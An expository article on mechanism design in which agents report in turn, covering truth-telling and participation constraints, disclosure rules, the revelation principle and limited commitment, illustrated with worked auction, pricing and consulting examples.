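# Truth-telling and participation constraints in mechanisms where agents report in turn

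## Mechanisms that hear from agents one at a time

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory that studies which rules lead to good decisions when the people involved know things that the rule-maker does not. Leonid Hurwicz, who founded the field, described a mechanism in 1960 as a communication system in which participants send messages and a pre-announced rule assigns an outcome to every possible collection of messages. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the Nobel prize that Hurwicz shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, states that nobody should presume that participants tell the truth, because "they will be truthful only if it is in their self-interest".

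A sequential mechanism collects messages from one agent at a time. The designer announces the rules and commits to them, the agents learn things privately and report in turn, and the rules determine outcomes and payments from the reports. The designer cannot check the reports against what the agents privately know, and usually cannot force anyone to take part. To get truthful reports and full participation, the designer therefore needs rules under which no agent gains by lying or staying away.

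Mechanisms often hear from agents one at a time. *Sequential Bayesian Learning with A Self-Interested Coordinator* (Wei and Anastasopoulos, 2023) studies a consultant who advises clients one after another on whether to buy a product, charges each a fee and learns from what each confides. *Sequential Information Elicitation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2012) studies a problem close to that of a committee chair who puts the same question to several experts in turn, each of whom might rather guess than do the work. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 1998) works out what an airline should offer a traveller who buys a ticket weeks ahead, when she knows only how likely she is to need it, and later finds out whether she does.

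### The basic terms

An agent's *signal*, which economists also call her type, is whatever she learns privately, whether about her own tastes or about some unknown fact. In the consultant example, the product is equally likely to be good or bad, and each client's signal is right more often than wrong. An agent's *outside option* is what she expects to get if she does not join. For a client, this is her expected payoff from deciding alone, using her own signal and whatever she has seen earlier clients do.

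A *history* is everything that has happened up to some point, including things that some agents did not see. Clients in Wei and Anastasopoulos's model can see who joined before them and what each one did, but not what anyone told the consultant. Suppose the second client sees that the first joined and bought. The first client may have reported a good signal, or she may have reported a bad one before the consultant told her to buy anyway. The second client cannot tell these two histories apart, and together they make up her *information set*.

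Her *belief* is the probability she gives to each history in that set. It follows from Bayes' rule whenever the rule applies. Suppose good and bad reports are equally common, and the consultant's announced rule is to recommend buying after every good report and after one bad report in four. Then the probability that the report was good, given a purchase, is 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.8.

The calculation works only because the client knows the rule and trusts it. The client can do so under *commitment*, which means that the designer fixes the rules before anyone reports and cannot change them after hearing the answers.

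A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* consists of a strategy for every agent and a belief at every information set. Each choice must be the best one available given the belief, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not apply after an event that has probability zero in the equilibrium, such as a client's refusal when every client is supposed to join, because it would require dividing by zero. Wei and Anastasopoulos require a "reasonable" belief in such places and note that game theorists have interpreted that word in several ways.

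### One buyer and a menu

The two kinds of constraint are easiest to see when there is no sequence of reports. A seller has an item and faces one buyer, who privately knows whether she values it at 6 or 2. The seller offers a menu with two options. She can buy the item for 4, or pay 1 for a half chance of getting it, with no refund if she loses. The menu includes a half chance because, as Courty and Li point out, when a customer wants only one unit, a seller can vary only the price and the probability of delivery.

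Choosing from the menu amounts to reporting a value. The item at a price of 4 is meant for the buyer who values it at 6 (the high type), and the half chance of getting the item is meant for the buyer who values it at 2 (the low type). Their net gains are as follows.

| Buyer's value | Item for 4 | Half chance for 1 | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 − 4 = −2 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 |

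A *truth-telling constraint* requires that an honest report give an agent at least as high a payoff as any false one. The high type gets 2 whether she is honest or lies, so her constraint holds with equality. The low type gets 0 if she is honest and −2 if she lies, so hers holds strictly. A *participation constraint* requires that joining give an agent at least as high a payoff as the outside option, which here is worth 0. This constraint holds strictly for the high type, who gets 2, and with equality for the low type, who gets 0.

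A constraint that holds with equality is *binding*. Two of the four constraints bind here, truth-telling for the high type and participation for the low type, and they stop the seller from charging more. If the seller raises the price of the half chance above 1, the low type won't take part. If the seller raises the price of the item to 4.50, the high type gains only 1.50 by reporting truthfully, so she switches to the half chance and the seller collects 1 from her instead of 4.50.

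The same two constraints bind well beyond this example. In the lecture notes *Microeconomics 2*, Ray (2012) gives the general argument for a seller who offers the most profitable menu to two types of buyer. A high type can always imitate a low type, and she values the low type's option more than the low type does. So if the low type is willing to join, the high type is too, and the high type's participation constraint is redundant. The high type's truth-telling constraint must then bind, since otherwise the seller could raise profit by charging her a little more.

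To get the high type to report honestly, the seller must leave her a surplus equal to the gap between the two values times the low type's chance of getting the item, here (6 − 2) × 1/2 = 2. If the seller cut the low type's chance to a quarter, at a price of 0.50, the high type would gain only 1 by imitating the low type, so the seller could charge her 5 for the item. This is why sellers often make the cheap version worse than it needs to be, so that customers willing to pay more don't choose it.

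Binding constraints leave agents indifferent, so the analyst has to specify what they do. Analysts usually assume that indifferent agents join and tell the truth. *Social Learning with a Self-Interested Coordinator* (Wei and Anastasopoulos, 2022) states this assumption explicitly. A seller who does not want to rely on it can charge 3.98 for the item and 0.99 for the half chance, so that both types strictly prefer to join and tell the truth.

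The seller's commitment to the menu matters even with a single buyer. A buyer who picks the item for 4 reveals that it is worth 6 to her, and a seller who can go back on the menu would then like to charge 6. If she expects that, she takes the half chance instead and keeps her surplus of 2. Ray describes a subtler case, in which both sides agree to the change. A buyer who picks the half chance reveals a value of 2, and before the draw the seller could offer her the whole item for 2 in total. She is no worse off and the seller collects 1 more. But the offer removes a high type's reason to report honestly, even though it hurts nobody once the report is in. If she expects it, she will pretend to be a low type, pay 2 and keep a surplus of 4.

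### Feasible mechanisms

A *feasible mechanism* is one that satisfies every truth-telling constraint and every participation constraint. Wei and Anastasopoulos define the term this way, and Ray uses it the same way. Some authors add technical conditions. For example, *Privacy-Preserving Disclosure and Welfare* (2026) also requires the expected size of the payments to be finite. Older writing tends to use "incentive compatible" for truth-telling and "individually rational" for participation.

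Under conditions that the next section sets out, the designer loses nothing by considering only mechanisms in which everybody is honest, because a truthful mechanism can reproduce whatever agents would do in equilibrium under some other set of rules.

The menu above is feasible, but a seller with no production costs never strictly gains from it over posting a single price. The menu is equivalent to tossing a coin to choose between a posted price of 2 and a posted price of 6. The high type always buys and pays 4 on average, while the low type buys half the time and pays 1 on average. The menu's revenue is therefore the average of the revenues from the two prices, which cannot exceed the higher of them.

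A menu can earn more than a single offer when its versions differ in more than the odds of getting the good. In Princeton University's *Screening by Self-Selection* (2009), an airline has 70 tourists and 30 business travellers a day. A restricted ticket costs it 100 to supply and an unrestricted one 150. Tourists would pay up to 140 for the restricted ticket and 175 for the unrestricted one; business travellers would pay up to 225 and 300. The best menu prices the tickets at 140 and 215 and earns 4,750, against 4,500 from the best single ticket and 7,300 if the airline could tell the two groups apart. The airline can't charge business travellers 300 for the unrestricted ticket because the restricted ticket at 140 would leave them a surplus of 85, which the unrestricted ticket has to match. With 40 tourists and 60 business travellers, the same menu still satisfies the constraints but earns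 only 5,500, while selling only unrestricted tickets at 300 earns 9,000.

The participation constraint can be harder to meet than the truth-telling constraint. In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet designed a mechanism for funding public goods, such as a shared drainage system, in which people report honestly and the group makes the efficient choice. But some people, once they know their own tastes, would rather not take part, so the mechanism works only if participation is compulsory. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences links this kind of difficulty to the fact that English villages enclosed fields and drained marshes much earlier than French ones, arguably because only French villages needed unanimous consent. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't test the explanation, since the two countries differed in many other ways.

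### What changes when agents report in turn

Truth-telling sometimes remains optimal when agents report in turn. If a seller has plenty of items and offers the same menu to a queue of buyers, each of whom cares only about her own value, what a buyer knows about the people ahead of her makes no difference. Groves mechanisms, a well-known family of payment rules, make each agent's payment reflect the effect of her report on everyone else. *Optimal Strategies in Sequential Bidding* (2008) proves that when agents announce their types in sequence in these mechanisms, truth-telling is still a best response if the others are truthful.

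Problems arise when an earlier report affects a later agent's payoff. Suppose Ann reports before Bea, each values an item at 6 or 2 with equal probability, and the seller has enough items for both. The menu is now slightly different: Bea can buy an item for 4, or pay 1 and receive an item only if Ann reported a low value. If Ann is honest, the second option still gives Bea a one-half chance of an item. As long as Bea does not know what Ann reported, the table above describes her situation exactly, and she joins and tells the truth.

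If Bea hears Ann's report before making her own, the mechanism is no longer feasible, even though the prices and odds are unchanged. When Ann has reported "low", the option priced at 1 delivers an item for certain. If Bea's value is 6, she gets 5 by reporting "low" and only 2 by reporting honestly, so she lies and the truth-telling constraint fails. When Ann has reported "high", the option priced at 1 delivers nothing. If Bea's value is 2, she would lose 1 by reporting honestly, so she stays out and the participation constraint fails.

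The designer has to write a separate truth-telling inequality for each information set at which an agent reports, using the agent's belief at that point. If Bea is told nothing, she has one inequality for each of her two possible values, and each averages over what Ann might have said. If Bea hears Ann's report, she has four inequalities, and a gain from telling the truth after one report can no longer offset a loss after the other. With five agents, two possible signals each and every report public, there are 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 inequalities, compared with 10 if no agent hears any reports.

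Hiding earlier reports from later agents is best in some settings, but not all. *Sequential Solicitation of Costly Information* (Shen, 2025) considers a principal who asks experts to do costly research, recommend an action and perhaps be hired to carry it out. The best mechanism approaches them one after another without revealing any of the history. In Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's mechanism, however, the designer tells each agent all the earlier replies, because an agent for whom finding the answer is costly may do the work only if she knows that she is likely to be *pivotal*, meaning that her reply will change the result.

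A seller can have bidders report in public without losing revenue. *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage* (2025) gives an example with two bidders, two identical units and three possible types of bidder. The bidders take turns in public. Each first claims the highest type or passes, and anyone who passed later claims the middle type or passes again. The proof checks incentives at all eight points where a bidder might have to choose, including those reached only after a bidder has departed from her prescribed play. The mechanism earns 191/45, the most a seller could get if truth-telling had to be optimal only on average over the other bidder's possible types. If truth-telling had to be optimal whatever the other bidder reported, the maximum would be 190/45.

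## Fixing the order of moves and the form of the reports

A designer cannot write down a single constraint before settling who moves when and who knows what. Six questions cover most of it:

1. Whom does the designer ask, and in what order? The designer can fix the order, draw it at random or let it depend on earlier replies.
2. When does each agent see her signal? She may know it from the start, learn it shortly before her turn, or have to pay for it.
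3. When does she decide whether to join? She may choose before or after she sees her signal, and once or in every period.
4. What does she learn about earlier reports? The part of a mechanism that fixes this is its *disclosure rule*.
5. Does she only report, or does she also act, for instance by buying a product or doing some work?
6. Which rules can the designer commit to: all of them, or only those for the current period?

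The information sets depend on the order of moves and the form of the reports. *Mechanism Design with Sequential-Move Games* (Xiong, 2024) models a mechanism as a set of histories, a rule for who moves after each one, and a grouping of the histories into information sets. *The Revelation Principle in Multistage Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2021) splits each period into four steps: agents see signals, send reports, receive messages and act. An agent's information set is then her record of what she has seen, reported, heard and done.

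Ann and Bea from the previous section each value an item at 6 or 2 and know their values from the start. The table counts the information sets at which each may have to report.

| Design | Ann | Bea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann goes first, Bea hears nothing | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ann goes first, Bea hears her report | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A coin decides who goes first, each learns only her position | 4 | 4 | 8 |
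| A coin decides who goes first, whoever is second hears the earlier report | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Ann goes first, the designer asks Bea only if Ann reported "high" | 2 | 2 | 4 |

When the designer asks Bea only after Ann reports "high", Bea has two information sets, the same number as if she always reported and heard nothing. But her beliefs are different, because she can infer Ann's report from being asked. With the menu from the previous section, she therefore stays out if she values the item at 2.

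When agents also take actions, the designer has more deviations to rule out. A client of the consultant has one of two signals, sends one of two reports and hears one of two recommendations, so she can face 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 information sets when she decides whether to buy. For each signal she has eight plans, because she can combine either report with any of four ways of responding to the recommendations. One plan is honest and obedient, which leaves seven deviations for each signal, or fourteen in total. The designer has to check plans that combine lying with disobedience, because a client who would gain from neither alone may gain from doing both.

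The disclosure rule can matter even when nobody has a private signal. *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games* (Makris and Renou, 2021) gives an example in which Player 1 chooses T or B and then Player 2 chooses L or R. Both players get 2 from T and L, and 1 from B and R. From B and L, Player 1 gets 3 and Player 2 gets 0. Player 2 can always secure 1 by choosing R.

If Player 2 learns nothing about Player 1's choice, they play B and R, and Player 1 gets 1. If he sees her choice, they play T and L, and she gets 2. She does better if the designer privately recommends T or B to her at random and tells Player 2 only whether she complied. When she complies, he thinks T and B are equally likely, so L gives him 1 on average and he is willing to choose it. If she disobeys a recommendation to play T, he plays R and she gets 1 instead of 2. She therefore complies and gets 2.5 on average.

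Makris and Renou take the order of moves as given. They think this is reasonable for a central bank's auctions, which have a fixed format, but problematic for negotiations like those over Brexit.

### Truthful direct mechanisms

Even with the order settled, agents could communicate in many ways, from sealed bids to rounds of haggling. A *direct mechanism* asks each agent only for her private information and tells her only what to do or what she gets. Under certain conditions, a direct mechanism with truthful agents can achieve whatever any other mechanism achieves in equilibrium. This result is called the *revelation principle*. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and several economists, including Myerson and Maskin, independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium by 1979.

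An auction illustrates the argument. Two bidders each have a value between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. They submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays her own bid. In equilibrium, each bids half her value. The auctioneer then switches to a direct mechanism, in which the bidders report their values and the auctioneer enters a bid of half the reported value for each. If both are honest, the same bidder wins at the same price as before.

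A bidder with a value of 60 has no reason to lie. If she reports 60, the auctioneer bids 30 for her, she wins 60 per cent of the time, and her expected gain is 30 × 0.6 = 18. If she reports 50, the auctioneer bids 25 and her expected gain is 35 × 0.5 = 17.5. She could also have bid 25 in the original auction, but she preferred 30. Every lie in the direct mechanism leads to a bid that she could have made in the original auction and had no reason to make.

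The same argument works for any mechanism and any equilibrium. The designer collects the agents' reported signals, works out which messages agents with those signals would have sent in equilibrium, and applies the old rules to those messages. An agent who misreports her signal gets what she would have got under the old rules by imitating someone with a different signal, and in equilibrium that would not have made her better off.

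The truth-telling constraints remain. *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (2022) points out that the direct mechanism must be robust to every message an agent might try, even if she always sends the honest one in equilibrium. Commitment also matters, since bidders report their true values only because they trust the auctioneer to halve them.

### Reports over several stages

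When a mechanism has several stages, an agent can lie early and then adjust her later behaviour to what she hears. *An Approach to Communication Equilibria* (Forges, 1986) extended the revelation principle to this case for Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's whole plan is a best reply to the others' plans, judged from the start.

Sugaya and Wolitzky explain the intuition by imagining that each agent has a personal mediator whom she controls. She tells him what she has seen and done, he exchanges messages with the original mechanism according to her equilibrium strategy, and he tells her how to act. She has no reason to deceive him because he does exactly what she wants. They then merge all the personal mediators and the original mechanism into one central mediator, whom the agents cannot control. This removes some of each agent's ways to deviate and adds none, so honesty and obedience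 remain optimal for her.

Sugaya and Wolitzky call Forges's proof "convincing but informal" and give a full proof. They show that for any deviation by an agent in the direct mechanism, the agent has a strategy in the original mechanism that leads to the same outcome. If the deviation made the agent better off, that strategy would too, so the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium.

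Nash equilibrium is too lenient for most sequential mechanisms, because it allows threats that nobody would want to carry out. If a threat works, the event that triggers it never happens, so including it in her plan doesn't lower an agent's expected payoff as judged from the start. In 1986 Myerson dealt with this by ruling out *codominated* actions. An action is codominated if the agent could not justify it with any belief that fits her own information and has the others avoiding codominated actions in future. An analyst can apply this definition without circularity by starting from the last period, which has no future, and working back.

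Myerson's next step was to delete the codominated actions from the game and look for Nash equilibria of what remains in which everyone is honest and obedient. The conditions for such an equilibrium are a finite list of linear inequalities. The outcomes that satisfy them are exactly those of sequential communication equilibrium, a concept he introduced. He argued informally that more elaborate communication would add nothing.

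Economists more often use *sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982. It requires agents' beliefs after an unexpected event to be the limit of the beliefs they would form if everyone made mistakes with probabilities that shrink to zero. Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that the revelation principle does not hold in general for this concept.

Their counterexample has two players and a mediator. Player 1 chooses A, B or C and then privately sees the result of a fair coin toss. The mediator chooses A or B. Player 2 learns only whether the two choices differ, and decides whether to punish Player 1. Player 1 gains 1 if the choices differ, loses 1 if Player 2 punishes her and loses 3 if she picks C, so C is never worth choosing. Player 2 loses 1 if he punishes her, unless she chose C and the coin landed heads, in which case he loses nothing.

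Suppose the designer wants the mediator to recommend A or B at random, Player 1 to obey, the mediator to make the same choice, and Player 2 not to punish. Player 1 then gets 0. If she switches letters, she gains 1 from the mismatch, so she is deterred only if punishment is certain. Player 2 is willing to punish only if he is sure she chose C and the coin landed heads.

In a direct mechanism with honest and obedient players, Player 2 cannot be sure that the coin landed heads. The mediator can never recommend C, even by mistake, because Player 1 would not obey, so she can play C only by her own mistake. She would then report whatever made punishment least likely, regardless of the coin. Her report therefore cannot help the mediator distinguish heads from tails, so Player 2 believes the probability of heads is at most one half and refuses to punish.

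The mediator can solve the problem with one extra message, a "free pass" promising Player 1 that her later report will almost certainly have no consequences. She is then willing to report truthfully that she chose C and saw heads. The mediator never sends the pass in equilibrium, but Player 2 can now also explain a recommendation to punish by supposing that the mediator sent the pass by mistake, Player 1 chose C by mistake and honestly reported heads, and the mediator then broke the promise by mistake.

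Sugaya and Wolitzky give each of these three mistakes a probability of 1/k. Without a pass, Player 1 slips to each wrong letter with probability 1/k⁴. The explanation with the pass is about 25 times as likely as a slip without one when k is 100, and about 250 times as likely when k is 1,000. As k goes to infinity, Player 2 becomes certain that Player 1 chose C and the coin landed heads, so he is willing to punish.

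The failure matters less in practice than it might seem. Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved that Myerson's recipe gives exactly the outcomes that sequential equilibrium allows under any communication system. A designer can therefore find the best outcome by considering only direct mechanisms, and add the extra message if it turns out to be necessary. For a relatively permissive version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the principle holds without any extra message. For sequential equilibrium it holds if any one of these conditions is met:

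- There is only one agent.
- Agents report but take no actions (*pure adverse selection*), as in most auctions and in the menus for Ann and Bea.
- Agents act but have no private information that affects payoffs, and their payoffs add up period by period (*pure moral hazard*).
- Each agent moves once and cares only about her own action and some unknown fact (a class of *social learning games*).
- No agent can ever be certain that another has deviated.

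Before Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, economists working on dynamic mechanisms tended to cite Myerson and consider only direct mechanisms, without quite claiming that this lost no generality. The theorem justifies the restriction when agents only report, but it covers only finite numbers of types and periods, and many of those economists' models have a continuum of types.

Experts who must work to get their signals are a harder case because they both work and report in private. But an expert who guesses usually gives a reply that a diligent expert might also have given. When she does, nobody can be certain that she shirked, so the principle still applies.

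All this assumes that agents can attribute a surprise to a mistake by the mediator. *Sequential Equilibria in Games with Communication* shows that direct reports and recommendations are not always enough when the mediator never makes mistakes. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that, even with such a mediator, the principle holds with a single agent and in social learning games, and very nearly holds when agents only report.

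### Asking in turn or all at once

The revelation principle leaves open whether a designer gains anything by collecting reports in turn. Xiong answers this for agents who know their types from the start, care only about their own type and the outcome, and remember their own past moves. Under perfect Bayesian equilibrium, asking these agents all at once can achieve anything that asking them in turn can.

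The proof averages over Ann's possible reports. If honesty is best for Bea both after Ann reports "high" and after Ann reports "low", it is also best on average, which is all the designer needs when Bea doesn't hear Ann's report. The converse fails in the menu for Ann and Bea. If Bea values the item at 6, honesty lowers her payoff by 3 after a "low" report and raises it by 3 after a "high" one, so it is optimal on average but not once she hears "low". The public two-bidder auction from the previous section is also consistent with the theorem, since it earned no more than simultaneous reports could.

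Xiong proves the same equivalence for weak dominance, which requires honesty to be a best choice whatever the other agents do. The equivalence fails for *obvious dominance*, a stricter standard that Shengwu Li proposed in 2017. A strategy is obviously dominant if, wherever an agent might first depart from it, the worst she can get by following it is at least as good as the best she can get by departing.

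Suppose an item is worth 6 to a bidder in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 6 is weakly dominant but not obviously dominant, because its worst result is worse than the best result of bidding 8. She gets 0 if she bids 6 and loses, but almost 6 if she bids 8 and wins at a price near zero.

In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. When the price is 4, a bidder who values the item at 6 gets at least 0 by planning to leave at 6 and exactly 0 by leaving at once. When the price reaches 6, she gets 0 by leaving and cannot get more by staying. Staying until 6 is therefore obviously dominant. Experimenters have tested whether people find this format easier.

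The order of reports does not expand what a designer can achieve when agents already know their types and can reason their way to an equilibrium. Designers ask agents in turn for other reasons. Signals may arrive late, as they do for the traveller who books weeks ahead. Signals may also cost money. A chair who wants the majority view of three experts, each independently right 80 per cent of the time, can avoid paying the third whenever the first two agree, which happens 68 per cent of the time. Agents may also find it easier to see that honesty is in their interest when they answer one small question at a time, as in the ascending auction.

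### When the designer cannot commit to later steps

A designer who can change later rules will use what early reports reveal, and agents will anticipate this. Suppose a seller can commit to today's price for an item but not to tomorrow's. The buyer values the item at 6 or 2 with equal probability, and both sides count tomorrow's gains at 90 per cent of today's. With full commitment, the seller would charge 6 on both days and earn 3 on average.

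If the seller cannot commit and the high type always buys today, anyone who waits must be a low type, so the seller will charge 2 tomorrow. A high type who waited would gain 4 tomorrow, which is worth 3.60 today, so she will not pay more than 2.40 today. Average revenue is half of 2.40 plus half of 1.80, today's value of the low type's payment, or 2.10.

The seller does better if today's price is 6 and the high type buys only half the time. One in three of the buyers who wait is then a high type. Charging 6 tomorrow brings in 6 × 1/3 = 2 on average, the same as charging 2, so the seller is willing to charge 6. The high type gains nothing by waiting and is willing to randomise. Average revenue is 1/4 × 6 + 3/4 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.85.

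Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, found this pattern in general for a designer who faces one agent. The designer can still optimally use a direct mechanism in which honesty is a best strategy for the agent, but the agent may tell the truth with probability less than one. This randomising is awkward to work with, because the analyst has to track how it changes what the designer learns and therefore which rules the designer will want to offer next.

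In *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, Doval and Skreta (2021) avoid the difficulty by separating what the agent reports from what the designer learns. The agent reports to a device whose inputs the designer cannot see. The device produces an outcome for the current period and a belief, which is the probability the designer should now assign to each type.

In the example, the buyer always reports honestly. If she reports a value of 6, the device sells her the item at 6 half the time, which reveals her type. In all other cases, the seller learns only that the chance of a high type is one in three. Prices and sales are the same as before, but the buyer no longer has to randomise.

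Doval and Skreta prove that devices of this kind can reproduce every equilibrium outcome when the designer faces one agent and commits one period at a time. In each period the agent sees the current mechanism and then decides whether to take part. Their proof allows the analyst to assume that the agent always takes part and tells the truth. The result also holds if her type changes over time in a way that depends only on her current type and the current outcome.

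The usual truth-telling and participation constraints remain, and the beliefs must average to the starting probability. Here they do, since 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2. The designer's later choices must also be optimal given the belief that the device produces, and in the example this constraint binds. If 60 per cent of high types bought today, only two in seven of the remaining buyers would be high types. Charging 6 tomorrow would then bring in about 1.71, so the seller would cut the price to 2, and high types who foresaw this would refuse to pay 6 today.

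Hiding reports from the designer can also change which mechanism is best. In a two-period sale to a buyer whose value can lie anywhere in a range, Doval and Skreta find that rationing the item can earn strictly more than posting prices. Skreta's earlier finding that posted prices are optimal covered only mechanisms that let the seller see the buyer's message. Bester and Strausz had already argued in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication* (2004) that the usual focus on direct communication was too restrictive.

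Doval and Skreta assume a single designer who at least follows the rules of the current period. An auctioneer who secretly breaks those rules too poses a different problem, as does competition between designers. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) find in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that when several designers compete for the same agents, a designer can gain by privately telling different agents different things about how the mechanism works, and that the standard direct mechanisms miss some of the possible outcomes.

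Truthful direct mechanisms may no longer be enough when there are several agents and commitment is limited. Bester and Strausz, in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, indicate that their result for one agent does not extend to several. Evans and Reiche (2008), in *Imperfect commitment and the revelation principle*, show that the result holds again if the parties can make payments to each other, unless at least two agents have private information. Most sequential mechanisms have at least two such agents, so to rely on truthful direct reports, a designer usually needs to commit to the whole sequence of rules before the first agent reports.

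## Writing the truth-telling constraints

Once the designer has fixed the order of moves and the disclosure rule and has committed to them, the condition for honesty takes the same form for every agent who reports once. Suppose that the agent's true signal is s and that r is some false report. Her truth-telling constraint at an information set is

Σ b(h) · u(s, h) − Σ b(h) · u(r, h) ≥ 0

Both sums run over the histories h that she cannot tell apart. She assigns probability b(h) to history h, and her payoffs at that history from reporting s and r are u(s, h) and u(r, h), respectively.

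The analyst calculates b(h) assuming that earlier agents reported honestly, and the payoffs assuming that later agents will. The agent's true signal determines her tastes and beliefs in both sums, since a lie changes only her report. Anything she pays or receives regardless of her report cancels out. In Wei and Anastasopoulos's model, for example, the consultant's fee does not depend on the client's report, so it affects whether the client joins but not whether she tells the truth.

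An agent's own signal can change her beliefs about earlier reports. In the consultant example, the second client saw the first one buy and concluded that the first report was good with probability 0.8. Suppose each client's signal is right 75 per cent of the time and the second client gets a bad one. Her signal is evidence that the product is bad, which makes a good first report less likely, so she lowers the probability to 12/17, or about 0.71.

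Suppose also that the consultant tells her to buy unless both reports are bad, and that she follows the advice. She gets 1 for a right decision (buying a good product or refusing a bad one) and 0 for a wrong one.

| First client's report | Second client's belief | Payoff from honestly reporting "bad" | Payoff from falsely reporting "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bad | 0.29 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

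When each row is weighted by its probability, she gets about 0.62 if she is honest and 0.38 if she lies, so the constraint holds strictly. If her signal is good, the constraint binds. Her report then affects the advice only if the first client reported a bad signal, in which case the two signals cancel out and either decision is right half the time.

The designer needs this inequality for every signal, every false report and every information set. If T agents each have two possible signals and hear no reports, there are 2T inequalities. If all reports are public instead, agent t can face 2^(t−1) records of earlier reports and has two inequalities for each, so the total is 2^(T+1) − 2. With twenty agents, making all reports public raises the number of inequalities from 40 to 2,097,150.

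The list is much shorter if an agent's payoff depends only on how many earlier agents gave each report. Agent t then has only t cases to consider, and twenty agents have 20 × 21 = 420 inequalities in total.

### How disclosure changes the constraint

The buyer in the earlier example values an item at 6 or 2 and can pay 1 for a half chance of getting it. This time, buying the item outright costs 3 or 5, depending on what an earlier agent reported. A high type gains 3 or 1 by buying the item, while the half chance gives her a gain of 3 − 1 = 2 at either price.

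If the buyer knows the earlier report, she has a separate constraint for each price. At a price of 3, she gets 3 by being honest and 2 by lying, so she tells the truth. At a price of 5, she gets 1 by being honest and 2 by lying, so she lies.

Now suppose that she has to choose without knowing the report and thinks both prices equally likely. If she is honest, she expects to pay 4 and gains 2 on average, so the constraint just holds. If the price is 5 with probability q, she gains 3 − 2q on average from honesty, so she lies when q is above 1/2. The low type would not gain from buying the item at either price, so her constraint always holds.

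The constraint depends on how likely a high type thinks each price is, which may differ from how common the prices are overall. Suppose the price is 5 when the earlier agent reports a high value, and the two agents tend to have similar values. A high type may then think a price of 5 is 60 per cent likely, even if the two prices are equally common. She expects only 1.80 from reporting honestly, so she lies.

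If the constraint has slack, the designer can disclose some information without violating it. Suppose the price is 5 only a quarter of the time and 3 otherwise. The designer could announce the price in two thirds of the cases in which it is 3, and otherwise say nothing. A buyer who hears nothing then thinks the two prices are equally likely, and she is still willing to be honest.

Hiding the earlier report helps because it replaces two constraints with their average, in which each gain from honesty is weighted by how likely the agent thinks that case is. Xiong's proof uses this averaging step, which works whenever a designer merges information sets. So hiding history never makes it harder to get the truth from an agent who already has her signal and only reports it. It can still weaken an agent's reason to pay for a signal, as in Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz's mechanism.

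Xiong calls a standard of honesty *additive* if honest reporting still meets it after this kind of merging. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is additive, and so is the standard for a cautious agent who judges each report by its worst possible result. If honesty has the better worst case at every separate information set, it also has the better worst case when the designer merges them.

Honesty can be obviously dominant when an agent knows the earlier report but not when she doesn't know it. Suppose that honesty gives her 3 and lying gives her 2 after one earlier report, and that honesty gives her 1 and lying gives her 0 after another. If she knows which report was made, honesty is obviously dominant. If she does not, honesty is not obviously dominant, even though it is better by 1 in both cases, because its worst result is 1 and the best result of lying is 2.

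### Bayesian, ex post and dominant-strategy constraints

The constraints so far are *Bayesian*, meaning that honesty has to be best on average, given the agent's beliefs and assuming that everyone else is honest. An *ex post* constraint requires honesty to be best for every combination of signals the other agents might have, still assuming that they report honestly. A *dominant-strategy* constraint requires honesty to be best whatever the other agents do. When prices of 3 and 5 are equally likely, the example above satisfies the Bayesian constraint but not the ex post one, because a high type who learned that the price was 5 would regret being honest.

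If agents know their own values and all report at once, the ex post and dominant-strategy constraints are equivalent, because any report another agent might make is the honest report for some value. The constraints can differ when agents report in turn. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, give the example of a second-price auction in which the second bidder sees the first bid. Suppose the first bidder values the item at 6, and the second plans to bid 7 if she sees a bid of 6 and 0 otherwise. The first bidder gets nothing by bidding 6 but wins the item for free by bidding 5. Truth-telling is therefore not a dominant strategy, because a dominant strategy must be optimal against any plan the second bidder might have, even one as strange as this. The ex post constraints still hold, because they only require truth-telling to be optimal when the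 second bidder bids her value.

Wang and Zheng prove that giving an agent more information can preserve or destroy the dominance of truth-telling, but never create it. Other agents may lie to influence how the better-informed agent reacts. In an ascending auction with random tie-breaking, they show that the auctioneer can safely reveal everything that happened at earlier prices and, once two bidders have decided to stay in, all choices at the current price. If the auctioneer reveals any more, honest bidding is no longer dominant.

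Apt and Estévez-Fernández (2018), in *Sequential mechanism design*, find that if truth-telling is dominant when agents report simultaneously, it is also dominant when they report in turn. This seems to be a different conclusion, but their definition of dominance holds later reports fixed, so it leaves out reactions like the strange bidder's and amounts to an ex post test.

They also point out that an agent who has heard earlier reports may have other strategies that are as good for her as honesty. Suppose Ann would gain 10 from a public project and Bea would lose 8. The project goes ahead if the reported gains exceed the reported losses, and anyone whose report changes the decision pays a tax equal to the loss this causes the others. If both are honest, the project goes ahead and Ann pays 8. If Bea hears Ann's report and then claims a loss of 1, the project still goes ahead and Bea is no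 worse off, but Ann pays only 1. The truth-telling constraint ensures that Bea cannot gain by lying, but she may still lie as a favour to Ann.

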